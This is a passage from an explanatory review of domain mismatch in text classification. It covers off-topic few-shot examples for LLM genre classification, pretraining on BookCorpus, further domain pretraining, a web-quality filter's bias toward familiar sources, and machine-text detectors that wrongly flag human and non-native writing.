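Merging the corpora gave the best result on new texts, though the score still fell by 11 points. Of the three single corpora, the Slovenian one had the lowest held-out score but did best on new English texts, perhaps because annotators with experience of the GINCO project labelled the new test set by similar rules. The corpora also differed in more than topic.

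### Off-topic examples in a prompt

When a large language model classifies texts by genre from a few examples in its prompt, those examples take the place of the training corpus, and they too can come from the wrong domain. In a small pilot, Roussinov and Sharoff showed ChatGPT five texts from each of two genres, labelled only "Class 1" and "Class 2", and asked it to list how the classes differed and then classify a new text. It was right 83% of the time with on-topic examples and 42% with off-topic ones. Guessing would give 50%, and with 72 trials, 42% could easily be guessing. Some of the differences ChatGPT listed were about topic. In one trial, where Class 1 was encyclopedic articles, it wrote that the "Class 1 texts provided are about musicians and their careers".

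Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, repeated the comparison with six models. They used the same corpus and topics, five-example prompts and a choice between two genres, again without describing the classes. They also tried adding detailed instructions to the prompt. These told the model to use features such as tone, sentence structure, purpose and grammatical person, and to ignore topic and length. (They found a similar gap in the detection of machine-written text.)

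| Accuracy, % | On-topic examples | Off-topic examples | Off-topic examples, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model with on-topic examples and only the fourth most accurate with off-topic ones.

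Each figure comes from 250 answers (ten test texts for each of 25 topics), which is enough to establish the gap. GPT-4o got 54 fewer texts right with off-topic examples, and Roussinov and colleagues report a statistically significant fall for all six models.

The evidence that the repair works is weaker. With the instructions, GPT-4o classified 18 more texts correctly and Claude 3 Opus 16 more, but the paper reports no significance test for these gains. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Because both conditions used the same texts, a paired test might give a clearer result, but it would require the answers for each text.

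All six models improved, however, and GPT-4o's scores barely changed when the researchers reworded the prompts. So the gain probably isn't due to the prompts' wording, though it might be partly due to the choice of texts. The experiment also can't show which topics or genres cause the most trouble, since each topic had only ten texts and one pair of genres.

The set-up may also be harder than ordinary use. Someone who wants to separate reviews from news would normally say so, but these models had to infer from the examples which difference mattered. If the examples differ in both topic and genre, topic is a reasonable guess. People still did better, with 88% accuracy in Roussinov and Sharoff's pilot.

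### Results with newer models

All six models are now old. Two later evaluations of genre and news-topic classification include newer models, but neither compares on-topic with off-topic examples, so they don't show whether the same gap persists.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared small fine-tuned classifiers, including X-GENRE, with nine large language models that were given a description of each task and its labels but no examples. On genre and topic, the fine-tuned classifiers beat most of the large models. Their lead was clearest on South Slavic genre tests, from which the researchers had removed many of the difficult texts. On three English tests, however, including the genre test on which X-GENRE had scored 68.8, GPT-5 had an average rank of 1.33 among ten models and never ranked below second.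 A strong model given the names and definitions of the genres can therefore do well without examples, which removes the risk of choosing off-topic ones.

Topic words are relevant evidence when the task is to classify news by topic rather than genre. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) trained a French relative of BERT to assign articles from 13 news outlets to seven sections, such as sport and politics. The model's macro-F1 was 84.7 on held-out articles from those outlets and 79.9 on articles from four others. A different mix of sections in the second test may explain some of this small drop. Three large language models given no examples scored between 75.8 and 77.5 on the four new outlets.

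The fine-tuned model's main weakness was the economy section, where it found only 52% of the articles. A person who read 40 of these articles without seeing the outlet or its label chose "economy" for 22 of them. Outlets seem to differ in what they file under that heading. This would be concept shift, which a better reading of the text would not fix.

Sobhy also added five or seven labelled articles from the original outlets to the large models' prompts. This improved none of the models' scores and lowered them by at most about one point. The examples may have done so little harm because the prompts defined every section, so the models relied less on the examples to infer the task. A change of outlet is also a milder mismatch than a change of topic.

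## Pretraining on novels: BookCorpus and later language models

Novels have also helped train models that classify news well. BERT, which underlies several of the name finders and genre classifiers described above, was pretrained partly on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books, mostly fiction. OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) was pretrained on BookCorpus alone.

The out-of-domain texts in the earlier cases were labelled, whereas BookCorpus is an unlabelled pretraining corpus. A model learns grammar, word meanings and some facts about the world by predicting words in it. Developers then train the model on a labelled corpus, which pairs inputs with the answers they want. A domain mismatch in the pretraining corpus usually harms performance much less than one in the labelled corpus, although it can still do some harm.

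### What BookCorpus contains

Researchers from the University of Toronto and MIT collected BookCorpus for a system that matches film dialogue with passages from books. They took free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books, and described the corpus in a few sentences and six statistics. Developers later trained more than 30 language models on it. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) supplies the missing documentation as a datasheet, a standard set of questions about a dataset's contents and origins.

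They found at most 7,185 different books among the 11,038 the collectors had reported. Of the different books, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six of those appeared five times. The copies have the same file names, so they must come from different genre folders. The collectors probably saved a book once for every genre it was listed under. Another 98 files were empty.

Romance made up 26% of the files in BookCorpus and fantasy 14%, and a separate folder held 600 vampire books. In 2021, romance made up 16% of all books on Smashwords. The comparison is rough, because the site had grown since the researchers collected BookCorpus, and only the BookCorpus figures include duplicates. The datasheet describes the collection as "not a significant source of nonfiction".

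Bandy and Vincent also found copyright notices that should have kept many of the books out. One sentence forbidding redistribution appears 111 times. At least 406 of the books were no longer free by 2021, and the writers had never consented to this use of their work. These problems would be just as serious if the models were only used on novels, so they are separate from the domain mismatch caused by the lack of nonfiction.

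### Why a model pretrained on novels can classify news

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, describe how they trained GPT-1 in two stages. First, the model read the books and learned to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Training adjusted the model's parameters to maximise

L₁(U) = Σ log P(uᵢ given uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁),

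where U is the text of the books, uᵢ is one of its tokens and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see. Then came fine-tuning on a labelled corpus C for a particular task. The researchers added a small output layer and trained the model to maximise

L₂(C) = Σ log P(y given x₁, …, xₘ),

where x₁ to xₘ are the tokens of a text and y is its label.

Only the first formula uses the books, and it contains no label y. A model can therefore learn from them that "court" often appears near "prince", but not that a text with "court" should get the label "not crime". In the invented crime-classifier example, that false link came from labelled novels. If developers fine-tune on labelled news instead, the model can learn that "court" often signals crime, whatever words appeared near it in the books. Held-out articles from the same labelled corpus then give a fair test, because they come from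 the target domain.

The reverse arrangement, in which a model is pretrained on general text and then trained on labelled examples unlike the text it will be used on, works much worse. The Chinese name finder that missed nearly all the organisations in web novels was built on BERT, and so were some of the genre classifiers that did much worse on a new topic.

GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, and Radford and colleagues note that their method does not require the tasks to share a domain with the pretraining text. To measure how much pretraining contributed, they also tested the model with only some of the pretrained layers kept. Each layer they kept improved performance, with a total gain of up to 9% on MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a test of determining whether one sentence follows from another, and its sentences come from sources such as transcribed speech, popular fiction and government reports.

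However, two of the three tasks on which GPT-1 did worse than the best earlier system used text from news. On one, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, its F1 was 82.3, against 86.0 for the earlier system. On the other, a smaller task similar to MultiNLI, its accuracy was 56.0%, against 61.7%. Pretraining on novels might explain these results, but the second task had only 2,490 examples, and small datasets are hard for other reasons. To find out, researchers would need to pretrain a second GPT-1 on an equal amount of news.

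Results for sorting news by topic are better. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports results for BERT fine-tuned on AG News, a corpus of 120,000 short news texts in four topics. BERT misclassified 5.25% of the test articles, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier network listed in the paper that did not build on a pretrained language model. BERT is a less extreme case than GPT-1 because its pretraining text also included English Wikipedia, which is closer to news than romance novels are.

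### Further pretraining on the target domain

Developers who have plenty of unlabelled text from the target domain can train the model on it between pretraining and fine-tuning. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues tested this in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) with RoBERTa, whose 160 gigabytes of pretraining text included news and encyclopedia articles, literary works and web pages.

For the news domain, the researchers collected 11.9 million unlabelled articles. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining with one pass through these articles, again training it to predict words blanked out at random. They then fine-tuned the model on labelled articles for each task and tested it on held-out ones. They did the same with biomedical papers, computer science papers and Amazon reviews.

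Any improvement might have come from the extra training rather than from the news text. As a control, the researchers further pretrained another copy of RoBERTa on computer science papers, which share little vocabulary with news, and fine-tuned it on the same news tasks. They also tried further pretraining on only the task's own training texts, with the labels removed, which takes less computation.

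The two news tasks were AG News and HyperPartisan. In HyperPartisan, the model judges whether an article is extremely one-sided politically. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| | HyperPartisan | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled training articles | 515 | 115,000 |
| Test articles | 65 | 7,600 |
| No further pretraining | 86.6 | 93.9 |
| Further pretraining on news | 88.2 | 93.9 |
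| Further pretraining on computer science papers | 76.4 | 93.5 |
| Further pretraining on the task's own texts | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| News first, then the task's own texts | 90.0 | 94.6 |

Extra pretraining on news did not improve RoBERTa's score on AG News. It added 1.6 points on HyperPartisan, but that is only about one of the 65 test articles, and scores varied far more than that between runs. RoBERTa probably had little left to learn about news. After the extra pretraining, it was slightly worse at predicting blanked-out words in news articles, while it improved in the other three domains. Task gains were also larger where the text was less familiar. In computer science, for example, the F1 for classifying why one paper cites another rose from 63.0 to 75.4.

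Pretraining on computer science papers lowered the score by 10 points on HyperPartisan and 0.4 on AG News. This is probably because fine-tuning can undo most of the effect of unsuitable pretraining with AG News's 115,000 labelled articles, but not with HyperPartisan's 515. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so they are weak evidence for this explanation, but an experiment by Sun and colleagues supports it. When they fine-tuned BERT on about 100 labelled film reviews, 0.4% of the full set, it misclassified 17.26% of the test reviews. Further pretraining on unlabelled text from the same task before fine-tuning reduced the error to 9.23%. With all 25,000 labelled reviews, the same step reduced the error only from 5.40% to 4.37%.

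Unrelated text isn't always harmful. Further pretraining on news slightly improved RoBERTa's scores on both computer science tasks and barely changed its scores on reviews. Gururangan and colleagues point out that reviews and news overlap, since newspapers also cover films and phones.

### A filter that learned to recognise sources

Later developers pretrained on far more text than BookCorpus could provide, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is boilerplate, spam or pornography, so they filtered it. Some of the filters are classifiers trained on labelled examples, and, as in the earlier cases, they can be applied to text from outside the domain their training data represents.

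For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to tell ordinary web pages apart from text in sources it considered good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Their "high quality" examples were 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages linked in popular Reddit posts. The other class was 240 million words from Common Crawl. The filter, a simple model that adds up weights for words and short phrases, reached an F1 of 90.4% on held-out text from the same sources.

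That figure measures how well the filter distinguishes the two sets of sources. Nobody had rated the texts for quality, so the test could not show whether the filter would identify good writing from other sources.

To see which texts the filter rated highly, the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The filter gives each text a probability of being high quality. School articles generally scored lower than professional news, as expected, because many of the pages linked on Reddit come from professional news sites. Differences among the school articles are better evidence of what the filter had learned. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, the researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food,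 and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

They then compared average scores for 968 schools with data on the schools and their surroundings. The following changes each went with a rise of about one percentage point:

- a 14-point increase in the share of the county's population that is urban
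- a 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

These effects are each small, but they add up. By the same estimates, a school in a wholly urban county would score about 12 points higher than one in a wholly rural county if it also had four times as many students, nearby homes worth four times as much, and a local share of graduates 40 percentage points higher. Still, all the factors in the analysis together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

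A lower score for rural schools isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody rated the school articles independently. So the researchers also tested the filter on texts that people had already judged. It gave similar scores to 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning works, it scored poetry and plays below nonfiction and novels.

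The clearest result comes from 12,100 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Topic was a shortcut, as it was for the genre classifiers. Essays with high marks scored about 8 points above those with low marks, while essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points above those on the question used for comparison, whatever their mark.

The filter therefore relies on familiar sources and subjects as a shortcut, and a language model pretrained on the text it selects will get less of everything else. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model on filtered text, so they did not measure the effect. They cite a 2021 study in which aggressive use of such a filter made language models worse at later tasks.

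### Whether domain pretraining still pays

Further pretraining on a domain's text still helps small classifiers, though it should add less now that general models are trained on so much text that few domains are entirely new to them. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) reports that further pretraining on legal text improved the results of ModernBERT, a BERT successor pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, on tasks involving US court opinions. The gain was 1 to 3 percentage points, about the same as for the original BERT.

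Results for larger models in medicine are less encouraging. BioMistral is the general model Mistral, pretrained further on biomedical papers. It beat other open models when it appeared in 2024, according to *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026). But in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), BioMistral and two other biomedical models were worse than the general models they came from at checking whether clinical trial reports include the required information. Most of the answers could be found in the reports themselves, so medical knowledge may have helped little.

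Another test, *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), measures how well models critically appraise biomedical articles. Google's MedGemma, which has extra medical training, scored within 0.02 of the general Gemma 3 model of the same size on every reported measure.

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, the study of relations between entities mentioned earlier, compares two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Christou and Tsoumakas gave one copy further pretraining on about 80 million tokens of unlabelled literary text, then fine-tuned both on labelled examples. On passages from novels, F1 was 0.742 with the extra pretraining and 0.740 without it. On biographical sentences, it was 0.912 either way.

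The researchers suggest that Llama had already learned from these novels in its original pretraining. The novels include classics such as *Moby-Dick* and *Persuasion*, which are freely available online. The experiment covered one model and one collection, so further pretraining might still help with fiction that is harder to find on the web.

Labelled examples made a much larger difference. The best small model, fine-tuned on literary examples without extra pretraining, averaged 0.833 on the two tests. Two large models that have since been superseded, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.578 and 0.530 when given a list of the allowed labels but no examples.

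Much of that lead probably comes from the small model having learned how the annotators used the labels. It led GPT-5.4 by 8 points on the biographical sentences, which people had labelled, and by 42 points on the novels, which GPT-4o had labelled. The small model could learn GPT-4o's use of the labels through fine-tuning, while the large models had only the list to go by. GPT-4o also used 90 relations outside the 48 it was supposed to use, but these made up only 2.3% of the relations it labelled. When the researchers counted them as "no relation", the small model still led by 32 points.

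Further pretraining helps more in domains that ordinary web text covers poorly. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, compared two ways of using 300 million tokens of specialised text. The first saved it all for fine-tuning. The second mixed it into pretraining from the start, as up to 5% of the text, and then fine-tuned on it as well.

Mixing domain data into pretraining, instead of using it only in fine-tuning, improved predictions of held-out text in all three domains tested. The error measure fell by 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, the domain most like web text. A model without the early mixing needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as much pretraining to do equally well. On proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters and early mixing outperformed one with 3 billion that was trained on proofs only in fine-tuning.

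The researchers attribute the benefit to less memorising. When a model trains only on a small specialised corpus, its predictions for new text start to worsen after about five passes. If the same corpus is scattered through general text, the model can go through it dozens of times without that happening. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports a related result in very small models: for both code and mathematics, mixing general and specialised text worked better than switching entirely to specialised text, and the models forgot less of what they had learned earlier.

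Few organisations can pretrain a model from scratch, however, and adding a domain to an existing model can weaken its other abilities. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), which describes a Chinese medical model, reports that in preliminary experiments it was hard to improve a well-trained general model's medical ability through further training without reducing its general ability.

The value of further pretraining also depends on whether a larger general model is available. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) compares small models further pretrained on German medical text with the next larger general model in the same family. On multiple-choice questions, the two smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, reached about 85% of the larger model's accuracy, and those with 4 and 8 billion reached more than 92.5%. The larger general models were still more accurate, but a hospital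 that can't run one on its own hardware may reasonably choose a smaller model with the extra pretraining.

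## Detectors of machine-written text trained on one kind of writing

Universities, publishers and conference organisers use detectors to find text that a language model wrote. To build a supervised detector, developers collect texts by people, often from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and have language models write others of the same kind. They then fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa to classify texts as human or machine-written. The detector gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a machine wrote it, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold.

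A lower detection threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human writing. A false accusation can damage a student's grades and reputation, so developers normally aim for a false positive rate of about 1% or less. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reports a rate below 1% for whole documents (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026, *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*).

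Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and language models wrote 500 of them. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 450 machine-written essays and 95 human ones, so about one in six flagged essays is human-written. With the same recall and a 10% false positive rate, it flags 950 human essays, and about two in three flagged essays are human-written.

### From peer reviews to other writing

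Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa separately on four collections of human and machine text and tested each version on all four. One collection contains peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences. MAGE covers ten domains, including news, stories and customer reviews, and its machine text comes from 27 language models. FAID contains student theses and paper abstracts, and MIRAGE covers five domains. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the recall at a 1% false positive rate.

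| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

The detector trained on peer reviews catches 99.9% of the machine-written text in held-out reviews but 3.4% of the machine-written text in MAGE. Its AUROC on MAGE is close to chance, so a developer who checked either measure on MAGE would have seen the problem.

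The results of the detector trained on MIRAGE are more misleading. Its AUROC on FAID is a respectable 0.920, but it catches only 4.2% of the machine-written text there. At the university above, such a detector would flag 21 machine-written essays and 95 human ones, so about four in five accusations would be false.

The two figures are compatible because AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A detector with 4.2% recall at a 1% false positive rate could still have an AUROC as high as 0.99. In an extreme case, where 8% of human texts score above every machine text and the rest score below every machine text, the AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that catches any machine text also flags at least 8% of the human ones.

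The recall figures also benefit from a threshold set to flag 1% of the human texts in the collection under test. A university without such texts would have to keep the threshold from the detector's original domain, and its false positive rate could be far from 1%.

These collections differ in the language models that wrote the machine texts as well as in domain. This matters especially on MAGE, which includes output from quite old models. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model has an AUROC of 0.725 on MAGE, well above the scores of the newer detectors trained on the other three collections. The change of language models therefore probably explains some of the fall from 99.9% to 3.4%.

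### Human text with near-certain machine scores

Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. They used the same language models throughout so that only the domain changed. Recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 58.8%, ranging from 27.4% on BBC news to 86.6% on posts from a Reddit debating forum, though the average AUROC was still 0.934. The detector trained on all ten domains had a recall of 80.1% at the same false positive rate, but the test texts were not the same.

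Of the 10,000 test texts, 99.4% scored either at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these confident predictions were right. Nearly all the confident errors were human texts misclassified as machine-written. Of the 5,000 human texts, 3,019 (60.4%) scored 0.95 or higher.

A detector can still have useful recall in these conditions, but only with a threshold far above 0.95. Many machine texts score even closer to 1 than the human texts do, so such a threshold can separate some of them from the human texts. Choosing the threshold requires human texts from the new domain. At the usual threshold of 0.5, or even at 0.95, the detector would flag about 60% of human texts as machine-written.

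Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) report a similar failure in *Detecting the Machine*. They trained detectors on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions, and tested them on ELI5, which pairs answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with answers by the language model Mistral-7B. A detector built on DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, fell from 88.9% accuracy on HC3 to 57.3% on ELI5, where guessing would give 50%. It gave human answers an average score of 0.853 and machine answers 0.9997, with higher scores meaning more likely machine-written. The AUROC was 0.876, so the detector still mostly ranked machine answers above human ones, and a higher threshold would have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

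The researchers attribute the collapse to HC3's formal style. This explanation is doubtful because 69% of HC3's question-and-answer pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. The switch from ChatGPT to Mistral changed only the machine answers, so it can't explain the high scores for human answers either. Differences in how the two collections were cleaned might be responsible, but the experiment doesn't test this.

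DeBERTa-v3 also performed unusually badly. It reached only 77.9% accuracy even when trained and tested on the same dataset, ELI5. Four other detectors built on BERT and related models reached 80% to 88% accuracy on ELI5 after being trained on HC3.

A new corpus can also lead detectors to miss machine text instead of falsely flagging human writing. On ELI5, two detectors of other kinds, a small neural network that looks for short word patterns and a classifier that uses measures of style, mostly classified human answers correctly but missed a large share of the machine text. Human answers averaged scores of about 0.1, as they should, but machine answers averaged only about 0.5.

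### Why the direction of transfer matters

A detector trained on one kind of writing may work on a second kind even when a detector trained on the second fails on the first. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, the MAGE detector catches 52.9% of the machine text among peer reviews, while the peer-review detector catches 3.4% of the machine text in MAGE. Peer reviews seem to be easy to classify, since every detector trained on other kinds of writing has an AUROC of at least 0.93 on them.

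In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 human-written Chinese texts from each of five domains: news, law, encyclopedia articles, literature, and answers from the question-and-answer site Zhihu. They had six language models continue, partly replace, rewrite or recreate the texts, then trained the same detector on one domain at a time.

The detector trained on news did best, averaging 87.5% accuracy on the other four domains and scoring at least 86.1% on each, including literature. The detector trained on literature averaged 85.4% on the other domains, including news. The one trained on Zhihu averaged 79.9% and fell to 61.8% on legal texts.

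Detectors trained on other domains did worst on literature, where the four of them averaged 78.2%. The news-trained detector scored at least 86.1%, so the other three must have averaged only about 75%. Training on news therefore carries over to literature better in this task than in finding names, where a model trained on the *People's Daily* lost more than half its F1 on web novels. Yang and colleagues suggest that detectors learn more general cues from news because its vocabulary and structure vary more, while those trained on Zhihu may learn patterns tied to the question-and-answer form. They did not test either idea.

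The threshold for each pair of domains was also the one that worked best on labelled texts from the test domain. The reported figures therefore exclude any errors from a threshold that doesn't carry over to a new domain, and accuracy in real use would probably be lower.

Zhihu answers look like better training material in *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where detectors trained on them often transferred better than detectors trained on film reviews. The researchers kept the language model fixed in each comparison, so the differences are due to domain. But their test domains included school compositions and academic papers, not law, and how well a source domain works can depend on the target.

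Pudasaini and colleagues report that, in English, detection depends strongly on which of two collections is used for training and which for testing, but their numbers support this less well than the paper suggests. They trained four kinds of classifier on 30 measures of each text, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The collections came from two competitions, PAN and COLING. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING has a wider mix, including Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The table gives the range of F1 scores in percent over the four classifiers. Its last row is calculated from the share of machine texts in each test.

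| | Tested on PAN | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PAN | 95.5–97.3 | 67.2–76.6 |
| Trained on COLING | 78.1–82.8 | 75.5–80.3 |
| Flagging every text | about 78 | about 77 |

One PAN-trained classifier scored 96.9 on PAN but 67.2 on COLING, while the COLING-trained classifiers scored about as well on PAN as on COLING. The researchers suggest that COLING's variety may have produced more robust detectors, but add that COLING may just be harder. The second explanation fits better, because two of the PAN-trained classifiers did about as well on COLING as the same kinds of classifier trained on COLING, while COLING-trained classifiers scored 13 to 19 points lower on PAN than PAN-trained ones.

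Most of the texts in each test are machine-written, so labeling every text as machine-written gives a fairly high F1 (last row). No PAN-trained classifier beat that score on COLING, and even the best COLING-trained classifier beat it on PAN by less than five points.

Even the best COLING-trained classifier was unusable on COLING's own test texts. In a breakdown of 10,000 of them, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts as machine-written, a false positive rate of 74%. It relied most on the number of paragraphs. The human texts it correctly passed had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, as did the machine texts it caught. The classifier used paragraph breaks as a shortcut, much as the genre classifiers used topic, and these breaks depend on how somebody copied or formatted a text. The PAN-trained classifiers relied more on the variety of parts of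 speech.

### What improves a detector in a new domain

Training a detector on more domains doesn't reliably improve its performance on a new one. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three of their four collections together and tested them on the fourth. The table compares the best of these detectors, by AUROC, with the best detector trained on only one of the three collections.

| Tested on | Best detector trained on one other collection | Best detector trained on all three others |
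|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.828 | 0.868 |

Pooling collections helped on MIRAGE and hurt on FAID. But a developer with no labelled target texts wouldn't know which single collection to choose, so pooling could still be safer.

A few labelled examples from the target domain help somewhat more. Shen and colleagues added a small set of new weights to RoBERTa, about 0.7% of the model, and trained them on many source domains to adapt quickly. They then made three small updates using ten human and ten machine texts from the target domain. In the MAGE experiment, average recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 58.8% to 62.5%.

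Combining the adapted detector with the original one raised recall to 69.0%. If p₁ is the original score and p₂ the adapted one, the combined score is

p = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂, where w = 2 · |p₁ − 0.5|.

The original score has more weight the further it is from 0.5. Recall improved in nine of the ten domains, most on stories written from Reddit prompts, where it rose from 55.2% to 83.2%.

A human text with an original score of 0.95 has w = 0.9, so its combined score is at least 0.855, even if the adapted detector gives it 0. At a threshold of 0.5, all the human texts that the original detector scored at 0.95 or higher would therefore still count as machine-written. The combination improves the ranking, but someone still has to reset the threshold, and ten human texts are far too few to find the score that only 1% of human texts exceed. Shen and colleagues had up to 500 human test texts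 per domain for this, and 1% of 500 is only five texts.

The largest improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on labelled target texts. FAID includes a test in which a detector trained on theses and abstracts sorts IELTS essays into human, machine and mixed. IELTS is an English exam taken mainly by non-native speakers. Accuracy was 93.7% in the original domain and 72.7% on the essays. Further training on FAID's separate validation set of such essays raised it to 91.5%. When the essays also came from unfamiliar language models, the same step raised accuracy from 67.7% to 88.2%. These accuracy figures don't show how many human essays the detector would still flag.

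Another option is to have a general language model classify the text, without training a detector on the source domain. The evidence comes from a 2026 PAN competition on distinguishing human from machine-written solutions to problems. All the training solutions were in mathematics, but 84% of the test was in other fields, mostly business. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, found that several cues that were strong in training were useless in the test. For example, the marker "Final Answer:", typical of the DeepSeek-R1 model, appeared in 93.6% of the training solutions and in none of the test solutions.

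Condrey dropped such cues and trained a classifier on more general ones, but its F1 fell from 0.886 on held-out mathematics to 0.690 in the test. Adding seven measures, mostly of vocabulary, had raised the held-out score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009. Two Claude models did much better without any examples. Condrey used their verdict when they agreed and the trained classifier's when they disagreed. This combination scored 0.850 and won the competition. A similar attempt with Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 scored 0.720, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Qing and colleagues found that the language models they tested generally failed without examples and did far better when the prompt included human and machine texts from the target domain.

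### People whose writing a detector misjudges

The best-known evidence of unfair accusations is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, reprinted as a chapter in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). They ran seven detectors on TOEFL essays by non-native speakers and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as machine-written but made almost no errors on the American ones. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

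Liang and colleagues attribute the false positives to low perplexity, meaning that a language model finds the text's words easy to predict. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. The detectors also flagged more of the American essays after the researchers had ChatGPT simplify their wording, and fewer of the TOEFL essays after it made their wording richer. The TOEFL result points to word choice as the cause, because if the detectors were only picking up ChatGPT's edits, they should have flagged more of those essays too.

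*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's reply that its own detector had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. This is a company's finding about its own product, and it doesn't contradict the results for the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested.

A more basic objection is that the two groups of essays, one written for an exam and the other for school, differed in topic and purpose as well as in the writers' first language. Park, Jeong and Kim avoided this problem in *Style as a Confound* (2026) by comparing two versions of the same document. Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works, supplied 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each with a version revised by a native-speaking editor. The table shows how often some of the 13 detectors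 flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written.

| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Detector trained on MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

If non-native wording were the main reason for the flags, editing should have reduced them, but only three of the 13 detectors flagged fewer texts after editing. The detector trained on MAGE flagged fewer than half as many, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged more. The bias that Liang and colleagues found therefore depends on the detector.

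Light editing also can't turn a non-native writer's manuscript into one that a native speaker would have written from scratch, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger gap between the two groups. The high rates for several detectors may instead reflect a mismatch with academic writing as a whole, because the study has no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. Binoculars' near-zero rate is encouraging, but the study has no texts known to be machine-written, so it can't show how many Binoculars would detect.

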